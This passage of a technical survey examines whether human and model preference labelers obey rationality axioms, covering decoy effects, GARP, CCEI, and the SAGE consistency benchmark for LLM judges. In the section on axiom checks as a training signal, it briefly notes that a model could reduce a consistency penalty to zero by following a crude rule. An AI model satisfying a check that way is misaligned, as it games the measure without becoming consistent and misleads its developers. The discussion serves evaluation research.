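For the same reason, regularity is the better test for pooled data. When every person has a fixed ranking, disagreement between people can make their pooled choices violate constant odds but not regularity, as long as similar people see both menus.

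### Which option to add

The effect of C depends on how it compares with A and B. In this example, A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for style, and B scores 4 for accuracy and 8 for style.

| Option C | Accuracy | Style | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate of A | 8 | 4 | C takes votes mostly from A (similarity effect) |
| Decoy: worse than A on both, but more accurate than B | 7 | 3 | A gains (attraction effect) |
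| Extreme: makes A the middle option | 10 | 2 | A gains (compromise effect) |
| Far worse than both | 1 | 1 | little or none |

Adding a near-duplicate option can lead a rational person to violate Luce's axiom. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers retold the example with buses. Suppose a traveler is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Under Luce's axiom, the traveler would choose each of the three a third of the time. A traveler who doesn't care about color will probably take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus double, even though the traveler's preferences haven't changed and neither original option is chosen more often than before.

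Similarity matters even when labelers see only two responses. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The log-odds of the stronger model winning were 1.37 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for two versions of the same model, and 1.26 times for two sizes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, whereas their results against other models imply 60.3%. One explanation is that two similar responses share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so labelers decide based on the few differences.

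Decoy effects are harder to justify, because adding a response that nobody should pick makes another one more popular. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that this can happen even if the labeler cares about the same attributes throughout. Suppose a labeler ranks the responses on accuracy and style, and gives each response one Borda point for every response ranked below it. With only A and B, A wins on accuracy and B wins on style, so they tie at 1 point each. Adding the decoy C changes the rankings to A, C, B on accuracy and B, A, C on style, so A now has 3 points and B has 2.

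Sometimes a third response should change the verdict because it reveals something about the other two. If B gives a wrong date for an event and C gives the correct one, a labeler who had missed B's error may switch from B to A after seeing C. That switch breaks Sen's condition, and over many labelers it could break regularity, but it makes the label more accurate. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) say that one reason to show several translations together is that finding a mistake in one helps people find mistakes in another. A menu test should therefore use responses whose relevant facts the labeler already knows, or treat such switches separately.

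### Evidence from people

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first documented the attraction effect in 1982, in consumer choices. In the standard experiment, people choose between two products that differ in attributes such as price and quality, with or without a decoy. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) reports that later researchers found the effect in choices about policies, gambles and delayed rewards, and even in frogs and amoeboid organisms.

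Two teams reported in 2014 that they had failed to replicate the decoy effect. Huber and colleagues replied that it appears reliably when experiments keep the main features of the original design. A badly placed decoy can fail to produce the effect or even reverse it, and decoys that are worse than both other options do little. These findings may not carry over to preference labeling, where responses aren't described by two numbers and one response is seldom worse than another in every respect.

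In a test closer to labeling, Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, with one to four on the screen. The researchers showed the same translation alongside different ones and compared its scores. A translation scored about half a point lower when shown with stronger ones. Showing it with similar translations lowered its score by about 0.2 points on average, but the direction wasn't consistent. Both effects are much smaller than the 8 to 14 points by which the translators' own scores differed when they saw the same translation twice.

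The number of translations on the screen had a larger effect. The weakest system's average score rose from 58.0 when translations appeared alone to 68.7 when they appeared in pairs, and the system that scored best alone rose from 80.4 to 85.4. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when shown alone but third when three or four translations appeared together. Some of this may be chance, but a developer should not mix scores from screens that show different numbers of translations.

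Bakshi and colleagues reanalyzed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four short chatbot answers on one screen. They treated the top-rated answer as the person's choice. If near-duplicates split votes, an unrelated answer should do better against Claude 2.0 when Claude 2.1 is also on the screen, and vice versa. The unrelated answer's odds were about 50% higher in these cases, with a wide 95% interval of 8% to 99%, but the researchers found no clear effect for related models in general. Different people saw different menus, so disagreement among them could also produce this pattern.

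### Evidence from models

Rajput and colleagues ran the most careful menu test. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then sent 299,463 requests to JEV, the commercial model that returns a probability for each answer on a list. JEV had to label short texts, such as bank customers' questions, by topic. A was the correct label, and B was the most plausible wrong one.

Every kind of added label, even one from an unrelated subject that received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds between A and B by more than noise could explain. The typical shift in log-odds was 0.20 to 0.52, against noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%, depending on its direction. On the banking questions, adding a label that wasn't a paraphrase changed the top answer in 5–6% of cases, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the question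 unchanged.

Adding labels similar to B lowered B's probability and shifted the odds toward A, as the similarity effect predicts. No similar label made B more popular. This is weak evidence about real decoys, because the added labels were only similar to A or B, not worse than one of them in every respect. The researchers leave tests of decoys, compromise and regularity to future work.

They also added a paraphrase of B. The table compares the average result with Luce's prediction and with the prediction that the paraphrase is a perfect substitute for B, as the blue bus is for the red bus.

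| | A (correct) | B (wrong) | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| After | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |
| Luce's prediction | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Perfect substitute | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |

JEV clearly violated Luce's axiom here, and this improved its answers because the correct label kept nearly all of its probability. Kev-4B, a small model that scores each label separately, came close to satisfying the axiom but lost accuracy faster as the list grew. On the harder questions, its accuracy fell from 74.7% with two labels to 57.8% with 255, while JEV's fell from 72.9% to 62.7%. A labeler that scores each response separately passes an IIA test by construction, so passing is not evidence of good judgment.

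**Model judges.** Bakshi and colleagues had four judges pick the best of three answers to each of 200 prompts. In some sets, the answers came from two related models, A and B, and an unrelated model, C. In others, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced B. The odds of a judge picking C over A were about 10% higher when B was present. The difference shrank to 3%, within the margin of error, when the researchers compared the odds separately for each prompt. Two of the judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a shift of about 13%.

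Pooling results across prompts can create this pattern even if a judge obeys Luce's axiom on every prompt. Suppose two related models are both strong on half the prompts and both weak on the rest. The judge's odds for the two models and the outsider are 9 : 9 : 1 on the first half and 1 : 1 : 9 on the second. Across all prompts, the outsider wins half of its direct comparisons with either related model. When all three appear, the outsider wins 44% of the time and each related model wins 28%, so the outsider's odds against either one rise from 1 to about 1.5. A researcher should therefore compare menus one prompt at a time.

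**Investments.** Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models on six axioms using portfolios with different returns and risks. For the IIA test, they added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the first two. Their index is 1 if the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other stay the same, and it approaches 0 as the change in odds grows. IIA scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. All but one of the models scored above 0.95 on transitivity.

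A score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds, which could be a fall in probability of only 1.4 points, from 99.9% to 98.5%. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the models' rankings were fairly stable and that the instability matters only when two options are close. Models with weak preferences also get better scores on this index because their log-odds have less room to change. Llama 3.1 8B's log-odds, for example, responded to differences between portfolios about one-fortieth as much as Gemma's.

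The study links IIA failures to position bias, which it measured by asking models to choose between two identical portfolios. But the published scores for the two are only weakly correlated, at about 0.24 across the 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the worst possible position score but an IIA score of 0.802. Gemma 2 9B had little position bias but an IIA score of 0.327.

*Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay) tested four small models on movie recommendations. The models violated IIA in 30–59% of cases and Sen's contraction consistency in 37–65%, but transitivity in only 5–13%. These rates are hard to interpret without each model's repeat rate, since the noisy labeler described earlier broke Sen's condition 38% of the time with no menu effect. Random choice would also give different violation rates, 25% for cycles and 50% when a model picks an option from three and then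 chooses between that option and one other.

The clearest evidence of decoy effects in models comes from older systems that have since been replaced. Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose among job candidates. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and the other had the reverse. Adding a third candidate with two and five years made both models more likely to hire the first, which breaks regularity. Averaged over all six orders of the candidates, the effect appeared in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and five of the six for GPT-4. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect.

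Results for products were less consistent. In *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), a decoy made Flan-T5 choose the target 20 percentage points more often when the target was the cheaper product, but 18 points less often when it was the more expensive one.

### Ranking four or more responses at once

Some labelers rank all the responses instead of picking one. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) treats a ranking as a series of choices. With four responses, the labeler picks the best, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. If every choice obeys Luce's axiom, the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. The chance that A ranks above B then equals the chance that the labeler picks A when shown only those two, so a developer can safely break the ranking into pairs.

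To check this, a researcher can have labelers rank A, B, C and D, and later compare A and B alone. As with order swaps, labelers may change some answers even when the same task is repeated, so only disagreement above the average rate of such changes across the two tasks counts as an effect of the set of options.

The few ranking studies suggest that the preference between two responses does depend on which other responses are present. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had five models rank the four answers to multiple-choice questions, then removed one answer and asked again. On a scale where 100 means the remaining answers kept their order, GPT-4o scored about 80 when the researchers removed a wrong answer and 66 when they removed the correct one. Llama 3 70B scored about 66 and 50. The models ran at temperature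 0, but the study doesn't report how often they gave the same ranking when asked an identical question twice, and the order of several wrong answers may be close to arbitrary.

Near-duplicates are common in this kind of labeling because developers often sample several responses from the same model. These duplicates do less harm if the developer uses pairs from the full ranking rather than only the top choice. Suppose the traveler from the bus example always ranks the two buses next to each other. The pairs then correctly show the car above the red bus half the time. But the car is the first choice 50% of the time and the red bus 25%, so a Plackett–Luce model fitted only to first choices predicts that the car would beat the red bus 67% of the time.

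Longer lists also strengthen menu effects. JEV's typical shift in log-odds grew from 0.26 with four labels to 1.02 with 255 when the extra labels came from other subjects. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as the number of options grew, models increasingly picked options near the start of the list, regardless of where the correct answer was. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen to people who score them. Showing three instead of one cut the average time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and reduced disagreement between annotators from 20 points to 17. The annotators said they could handle between two and four.

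Choosing the other responses on each screen at random keeps any one system from always being compared with strong responses or always with weak ones. Asking about each response separately avoids menu effects but can reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked JEV a yes/no question about each label instead of showing a list, adding labels barely changed the scores, but the top-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often.

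## Testing choices under budgets and stated prices

A choice from a menu shows which response a labeler prefers, but not how much of one quality they would give up for another. A budget test measures that trade-off by having the labeler divide a fixed sum between goods, such as accuracy and style, at prices the researcher changes from one question to the next. Each purchase is evidence about preferences because the researcher knows what else the labeler could have bought.

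### From one purchase to GARP

Suppose a labeler has 12 units to spend and makes two purchases:

| Prices (accuracy, style) | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 accuracy, 5 style | 12 | 9 |
| 2, 1 | 5 accuracy, 2 style | 12 | 9 |

As in the earlier five-coin example, the labeler bought more of whichever quality was more expensive. Each time, they could have bought the other bundle and had three units left over, so the two purchases contradict each other.

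These purchases violate the **weak axiom** of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who buys bundle x when they could afford a different bundle y never buys y when they could afford x.

The **strong axiom** extends this rule to chains of purchases. Here a labeler spends five units on accuracy, style and brevity:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
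| 2, 1, 2 | X = (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 1 | Y = (0, 2, 1) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 2 | Z = (1, 0, 2) | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The labeler chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. No two purchases contradict each other, because X was too expensive when the labeler bought Y, Y was too expensive when the labeler bought Z, and Z was too expensive when the labeler bought X. The choices therefore satisfy the weak axiom, but they violate the strong axiom because they form a cycle. With only two goods, any choices that satisfy the weak axiom also satisfy the strong one.

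Both axioms are too strict for an indifferent labeler. If accuracy and style each cost 1 and the labeler values them equally, they might buy 12 units of accuracy one day and 12 of style the next. The generalized axiom (GARP) permits this because it forbids a cycle only if at least one rejected bundle was cheaper than the one bought. The purchases in both tables violate GARP.

### Afriat's theorem

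Besides linking GARP to the existence of a utility function, Afriat's theorem turns the test into a set of inequalities. Let x₁, …, x_T be the bundles someone bought at prices p₁, …, p_T. The purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers u_t, and positive numbers λ_t, such that

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

for every pair of purchases s and t.

Here u_t is the utility of bundle t, and λ_t is the value of one more unit of money when that bundle is bought. In the two-purchase example, the other bundle costs three units less each time, so the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

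When the numbers exist, they define a utility function. Let U(x) be the smallest value of u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t) over all purchases t. This function is continuous, increasing and concave, and the inequalities guarantee that U(x_t) = u_t. Any other bundle the person could afford at prices p_t costs no more than x_t, so its utility is at most u_t.

### Labelers who only pick responses

Most preference labelers pick from a menu and never see a price. Picking A then reveals a preference for A over everything else on the menu. If the researcher treats each pick as a strict preference, some ranking explains all the picks exactly when they contain no cycle. For example:

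- From A, B and C, the labeler picks A.
- From B and D, the labeler picks B.
- From A and D, the labeler picks D.

The labeler chose A over B, B over D, and D over A, so no ranking is consistent with all three choices, although the labeler never saw the same two options together twice. If every menu has two responses, this is the same as testing pairwise comparisons for cycles.

Choices under a budget can give evidence of strict preference that choices from a menu can't. A buyer who passes over a cheaper bundle could have bought it and something extra, which suggests that they strictly prefer the bundle they chose. A labeler who picks poem A over poem B gives up nothing extra and might be indifferent between them. Indifference among all the options would explain any set of picks, including a cycle, so to find a violation the researcher has to assume that picks are strict or offer a tie option.

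### Measuring the size of a violation

GARP either holds or fails, so researchers also use the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) to measure how badly it fails. They shrink every budget to a fraction e of its size and ignore any rejected bundle that costs more than the smaller budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the two-purchase example, each rejected bundle cost 9 of the 12 units, so the CCEI is 9/12 = 0.75.

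Many studies would interpret a CCEI of 0.75 as the buyer wasting 25% of their money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues against that interpretation. In one example, a buyer purchases two different bundles on separate occasions, spending 1 unit each time. The bundle not chosen would have cost 0.5 on one occasion and 0.8 on the other. The CCEI is 0.8, because ignoring the 0.8 comparison is enough to remove the contradiction. But by buying each bundle at the other's prices, the buyer could have had both for 1.3 units instead of 2, saving 35% rather than the 20% that the CCEI would suggest.

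The index also doesn't measure how often a buyer is inconsistent. Echenique imagines Alice, who follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten and another in the tenth, and Bob, who alternates between the same two sets. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. In another example, moving a buyer's two sets of preferences further apart raises the CCEI, so a buyer whose preferences change more appears more rational.

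*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index as straightforward to interpret. On this view, a CCEI of 0.8 means that some utility function fits the purchases if we allow the buyer to overspend by up to 20% of the budget each time. The paper also cites a psychological interpretation, in which the buyer cannot distinguish between similar bundles. Under either interpretation, the index does not measure how often someone contradicts themselves, so a researcher should also report the share of runs with any violation.

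**Money-pump measures** are based on the profit a trader could make from the labeler's inconsistent choices. In the two-purchase example, the trader buys (5, 2) for 9 at the first prices and sells it to the labeler for 12 at the second. The trader also buys (2, 5) for 9 at the second prices and sells it to the labeler for 12 at the first. The profit is 6 on sales of 24, or 25%. For Echenique's two bundles, the profit is 35% of sales.

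The CCEI and the money pump can give very different results when two bundles cost the same. Suppose a labeler buys (4, 8) at prices (1, 1), when (8, 4) also costs 12. At prices (2, 1), they spend 20 on (8, 4), although (4, 8) costs only 16. This violates GARP, and the money-pump measure is 4 out of 32 spent, or 12.5%. But the CCEI is 1, because shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, removes the first comparison. If the second bundle were (8.01, 4), it would slightly exceed the budget of 12 at the first prices, so GARP would hold and the money-pump measure would be zero.

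Andrews shows how to avoid such ties. If the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous range, the labeler spends the whole budget, and no choice depends on the prices in other questions, then with probability one the CCEI is 1 exactly when GARP holds. When the labeler is a model, the last condition is a reason to ask each question in a fresh conversation.

Neither measure works for menus without prices. For those, a researcher can report the Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of choices that a single ranking explains. In the earlier round robin of five responses, the ranking A, B, C, D, E explained nine of the ten verdicts, so the index is 0.9, even though three of the ten triples were cyclic.

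### Budget experiments on models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported the first budget test of a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, which is now mainly of historical interest. They asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. They ran this 100 times in each of four domains and gave people the same tasks.

| Domain | Goods | GPT-3.5 runs without violations | Average CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Average CCEI, people |
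|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | two uncertain payoffs | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | money today or in a month | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Social | money for oneself or another | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | meat and tomatoes | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But with only two goods, it could not detect a cycle like the one among X, Y and Z. Someone could also get a perfect score by following a simple rule, such as always spending half the budget on each good or always buying only the cheaper one. GPT-3.5 followed neither rule exactly. The researchers' estimates imply that it shifted spending toward the cheaper good but still bought some of the other.

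GPT-3.5's consistency depended heavily on how the choices were presented. When the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, its average CCEI fell to between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the domain. When it had to pick from 11 listed bundles instead of naming its own, the average fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's scores also fell, but by less.

Two years later, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 in both domains, whether they named a bundle or picked from 21 options. The two small models still did worse when picking from the options. Llama 3.1 8B's risk score fell from 0.953 to 0.853, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 0.980 to 0.902. Asking all 25 questions in one prompt also lowered the small models' scores,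 with Qwen's risk score falling to 0.739.

In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) reports that telling OpenAI's o1-mini to act as a specialist made it far less consistent. Its average CCEI fell from 0.916 without a role to 0.298 as an economist and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert. These numbers are hard to believe. Without a role, the model violated GARP in 99 of 100 runs, but in only 70 of 100 when Wen repeated the test. As a biotechnology expert, it violated GARP in 88 of 100 runs. The 12 runs without violations must have scored 1, so the other 88 must have averaged less than 0.01. A score that low requires a cycle in which every rejected bundle cost under 1% of the budget. Invalid answers or a scoring error are more likely explanations than a change in preferences.

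Wang and colleagues gave their four models 14 personas, including occupations, and found no significant effect on the CCEI in any of 112 comparisons. Personas did change the models' choices in other economic games, such as how much money to offer another player. So a persona can change a model's preferences without making them inconsistent. A researcher should keep the persona fixed throughout a test, because choices made under different personas could look inconsistent together even if the preferences under each persona are consistent.

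### Budgets for moral choices

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied the method to opinions. Models rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. One statement was that using personal data without consent is acceptable if society benefits greatly. In the simplest version of the budget, the ratings had to add up to 12, with one statement counting double, so a model that agreed more with one statement had to agree less with another. Other rounds measured disagreement with some of the statements instead, since a respondent's ideal answer is not always the highest rating.

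Each of 39 models answered up to 160 such questions with 100 options each. Because the options were a random sample of the allowed answers, a model's preferred answer could be missing, which could make even a consistent model violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated respondents that picked at random from the same lists.

Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of the random respondents. About two would do so if every model chose at random, so some of the seven probably had fairly stable preferences. For the other 32, the test could not rule out random choice. Several models always picked "Option 1", which amounts to answering at random when the options are in random order. The seven included Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so success did not depend only on size. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about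 current ones.

### Consistency of stated prices

Instead of watching what a labeler buys, a researcher can ask what something is worth. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms:

- **Item question:** what is the most this person would pay for the item?
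- **Pair question:** given two items with listed prices, how much would the second price have to change to make the person indifferent?

Suppose flight A costs $300 and flight B costs $380. If the model estimates that the person would pay up to $350 for A and $460 for B, then A is worth $50 more than its price and B is worth $80 more. B's price could therefore rise by $30 before the person became indifferent between the flights. If the model's answer to the pair question is "$10", the two results differ by $20. If it is "−$15", they imply opposite rankings of the flights.

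The researchers also compared answers across pair questions. If the answer is $50 for A and M and −$20 for M and B, it should be $30 for A and B. They then searched for the item values that came closest to all the answers and measured the typical remaining error. Each item could have any value, so a failure did not depend on assumptions about which features the person cared about.

The researchers asked each of the 300 questions 15 times and averaged the answers to cancel out most of the noise. The table gives the error that remained under the best-fitting values, as a share of the listed prices. The last two columns compare item and pair questions on 48 pairs.

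| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Item and pair answers differ significantly | Answers favor different offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
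| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The researchers tested each of nine combinations of domain and preference description separately. For five models, no set of item values fitted the answers in any of the nine. For Qwen, the test detected this failure in only four. Qwen's low count is probably due to noise rather than consistency, since it also had the largest error on hotels. Noisy answers make a real inconsistency harder to confirm, and some noise remains even after averaging 15 answers.

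For flights and apartments, the errors were small in money terms, and answers to the two kinds of question clearly favored different offers in at most one pair in eight. The direction of preference was therefore much more stable than its size. The investment choices that Buchanan and Foster studied showed the same pattern. This is a problem for reward models because they have to learn both the direction and the size of preferences.

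Some of the inconsistency may come from the assumption that an item's value minus its price measures how good the offer is. That assumption is reasonable for a cheap flight, but a tenant on a tight budget may value an extra $100 more when the rent is already high. The study has no human comparison. People's stated prices also depend on how the question is worded, so it is unclear whether the models were less consistent than the people they were meant to represent.

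### Axiom checks as a training signal

Andrews proposes using these tests to train AI systems as well as to evaluate them. A program would generate budget problems, collect the model's choices, and compute a penalty of 1 − CCEI, which is 0.25 for the purchases with a CCEI of 0.75. Training would then push the penalty toward zero.

The proposal also covers beliefs. If a model gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance, a trader can sell it two bets for a total of $1.10, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet pays out, so the model loses 10 cents either way. Bruno de Finetti proved that such guaranteed losses are possible exactly when no probability distribution fits the stated chances. The size of the loss can serve as a penalty. For choices that involve both beliefs and preferences, Andrews uses a similar theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota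 Saito.

The "if and only if" in these theorems matters more for training than for a one-time evaluation. If a developer penalizes only direct contradictions between two purchases, training could remove all of them and still leave the three-way cycle among X, Y and Z. If the developer instead penalizes every violation of GARP and the penalty reaches zero, then by Afriat's theorem some utility function fits all the choices, and the developer does not have to specify that function in advance.

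The guarantee covers only the choices the model made. New prices, or the same prices worded differently, could reveal new violations. Andrews recommends including several wordings of each problem, and suggests that a second model could search for problems likely to expose a contradiction. The guarantee also does not cover a model that gets close to zero without reaching it, and Echenique's objections to the CCEI apply in that case.

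A model could also reduce the penalty to zero by following a crude rule, such as spending half of every budget on each good. For this reason, and because coherent aims can still be bad, Andrews says that developers should combine the penalty with other training signals. Choosing the axioms also requires judging what counts as rational. For example, the Echenique–Saito test penalizes a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which may be sensible caution in an AI system. Andrews reports no training experiments. The closest evidence cited for GARP is a forecasting model that predicted consumers' choices better after training on artificial data that satisfied the axiom. This does not show that the penalty would make a labeler more consistent.

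### From budgets to texts

A high score on a budget task is weak evidence that a model will compare texts consistently. The task states prices as numbers, so a model can apply the same formula to every question. It has no such formula when comparing texts, because it first has to judge how accurate or well written each response is. DeepSeek-V3 had nearly perfect budget scores, yet its successor, DeepSeek-V3.1, reversed 53% of its verdicts on news summaries in one of the order-swap tests by Zarei and colleagues. These are different versions, but the update alone is unlikely to explain such a gap.

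The question format also affects consistency. GPT-3.5 and the small models were most consistent when they named their own bundle and less consistent when they picked from a list, as labelers do. Ford and colleagues' questions are closer to labeling because they describe the options in words, and even recent models gave incompatible answers to them. But those questions ask for dollar amounts, which most labelers never have to give.

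Budget tasks would be more informative if the goods were qualities of a response. A researcher could give a labeler a fixed number of minutes to improve a draft, and vary how many factual errors or awkward sentences each minute would fix. The choices would show how many awkward sentences the labeler considers as bad as one factual error. The researcher could then have the same labeler compare drafts that differ only in their numbers of factual errors and awkward sentences, and check whether the comparisons imply the same trade-off.

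## Comparing people and models on the same tests

Most of the studies above tested either people or models, so their results can't show which group is more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same task. Their test suite, SAGE, checks order symmetry and transitivity together and doesn't require known correct answers.

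### How SAGE works

SAGE has 650 questions, most of them from RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and the rest from real conversations with chatbots. Each question comes with six answers. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote them, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are closer in quality. The labeler compares all 15 pairs in both orders and may call a tie, which gives 30 verdicts per question. Two scores summarize them:

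- **Intra-pair instability (IPI)** is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two orders give different results. It is a flip rate that also counts a tie in one order and a winner in the other.
- **Weak total order violation (TOV)** is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change before all of them fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

Lower is better for both. A labeler who flips a coin on every pair has an average IPI of 0.5, and one who picks A, B or a tie with equal probability has an average of 0.667.

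| Labeler | IPI, easy set | IPI, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.160 | 0.460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 |

People had a lower IPI than 6 of the 13 models on the easy set and 10 on the hard set. Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the human scores that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. Newer models have since replaced all 13 models.

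IPI mixes order bias with noise. Feng and colleagues asked about each of 800 pairs 20 times and estimated that at least 97% of verdicts match the most common one for their pair. If 3% don't, asking the same question twice can produce different answers on up to about 6% of pairs, which is close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's total IPI of 7.2% on the easy set. IPI hardly changed over ten runs or at different temperatures, but this shows only that the average is reproducible. Even a judge that flipped a coin would have an IPI within about one percentage point of 50% on nearly every run.

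### The two orders went to different people

The human scores come from 20 graduate students, who judged a sample of 50 questions. To keep memory from influencing the results, Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students. The human IPI therefore includes disagreement between people, while a model's IPI reflects only the model's disagreement with itself.

Disagreement between students could alone produce the whole human score. Suppose every student has a fixed ranking that doesn't depend on the order of the answers, and on each pair 79% of students prefer one answer and 21% the other. Two randomly chosen students then disagree 2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 33% of the time, which matches the hard-set IPI of 0.332. That is a normal rate of disagreement for annotators. Feng and colleagues cite 66% agreement between people in AlpacaFarm, an earlier project on chatbot comparisons,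 and their own students agreed on 66.8% of hard pairs.

If the students also waver, the score still overstates how much each one wavers. Suppose half the students pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick it 50% of the time, whichever option comes first. One student asked twice changes the verdict 34% of the time on average, but two students chosen at random disagree 42% of the time. In general, the difference between these two rates is twice the covariance, across people, between the chance of picking A when it comes first and the chance of picking it when it comes second. The difference is positive whenever people who favor A in one order also tend to favor it in the other.

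Yagubyan similarly compares the two judges' 86% agreement with their own majority verdicts to published rates of agreement between different people, which are 81% on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena. The two judges' 76% agreement with each other is more comparable to these human figures, and falls between them. The human figures also depend on whether ties are counted. Feng and colleagues cite 63% for MT-Bench because they include ties, which the 81% figure excludes.

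The human sample in SAGE is also small. Fifty questions give 750 pairs, so the 95% margin of error on the hard-set IPI is at least 0.034, and more if pairs from the same question resemble one another. The difference of 0.001 between people and Qwen3-235B is far too small to show a real difference in consistency. The models' scores also cover all 650 questions, which may be easier or harder on average than the 50 that people saw. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that both inconsistency and disagreement with people depend on how close the two items in a pair are, and that close pairs produce most of the inconsistency but often matter least for recovering a ranking.

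### Separating cycles from order flips

Most of TOV comes from order flips, not cycles. A ranking gives a pair the same result in both orders, so every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change to fit one. So with 15 pairs, TOV is at least 15 times IPI. Subtracting 15 times IPI from TOV leaves a minimum for the changes due to cycles beyond order flips. Feng and colleagues do not report the split below, which is calculated here from their published averages.

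| Labeler | TOV, hard set | Minimum due to flips (15 × IPI) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 6.70 | 6.54 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.87 | 8.60 | 0.27 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4.08 | 3.75 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.76 | 6.90 | 0.86 |
| People | 6.52 | 4.98 | 1.54 |

The remainder is only a minimum because a flipped pair can fit a ranking in more than one way, which can hide a cycle. Llama-3.1-8B has a small remainder partly because it flips on more than half of the pairs, leaving few firm verdicts that could conflict. Reversing a firm verdict takes two changes, one for each order, so even the human remainder of 1.54 amounts to less than one misplaced pair per question.

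On the hard set, people have a larger remainder than any of the 13 models. On the easy set, the remainder is close to zero, at 0.06 for people and 0.01 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The hard-set result for people could come from pooling answers from 20 students with different tastes, so it doesn't show that any one student had cyclic preferences.

### What made the judges more consistent

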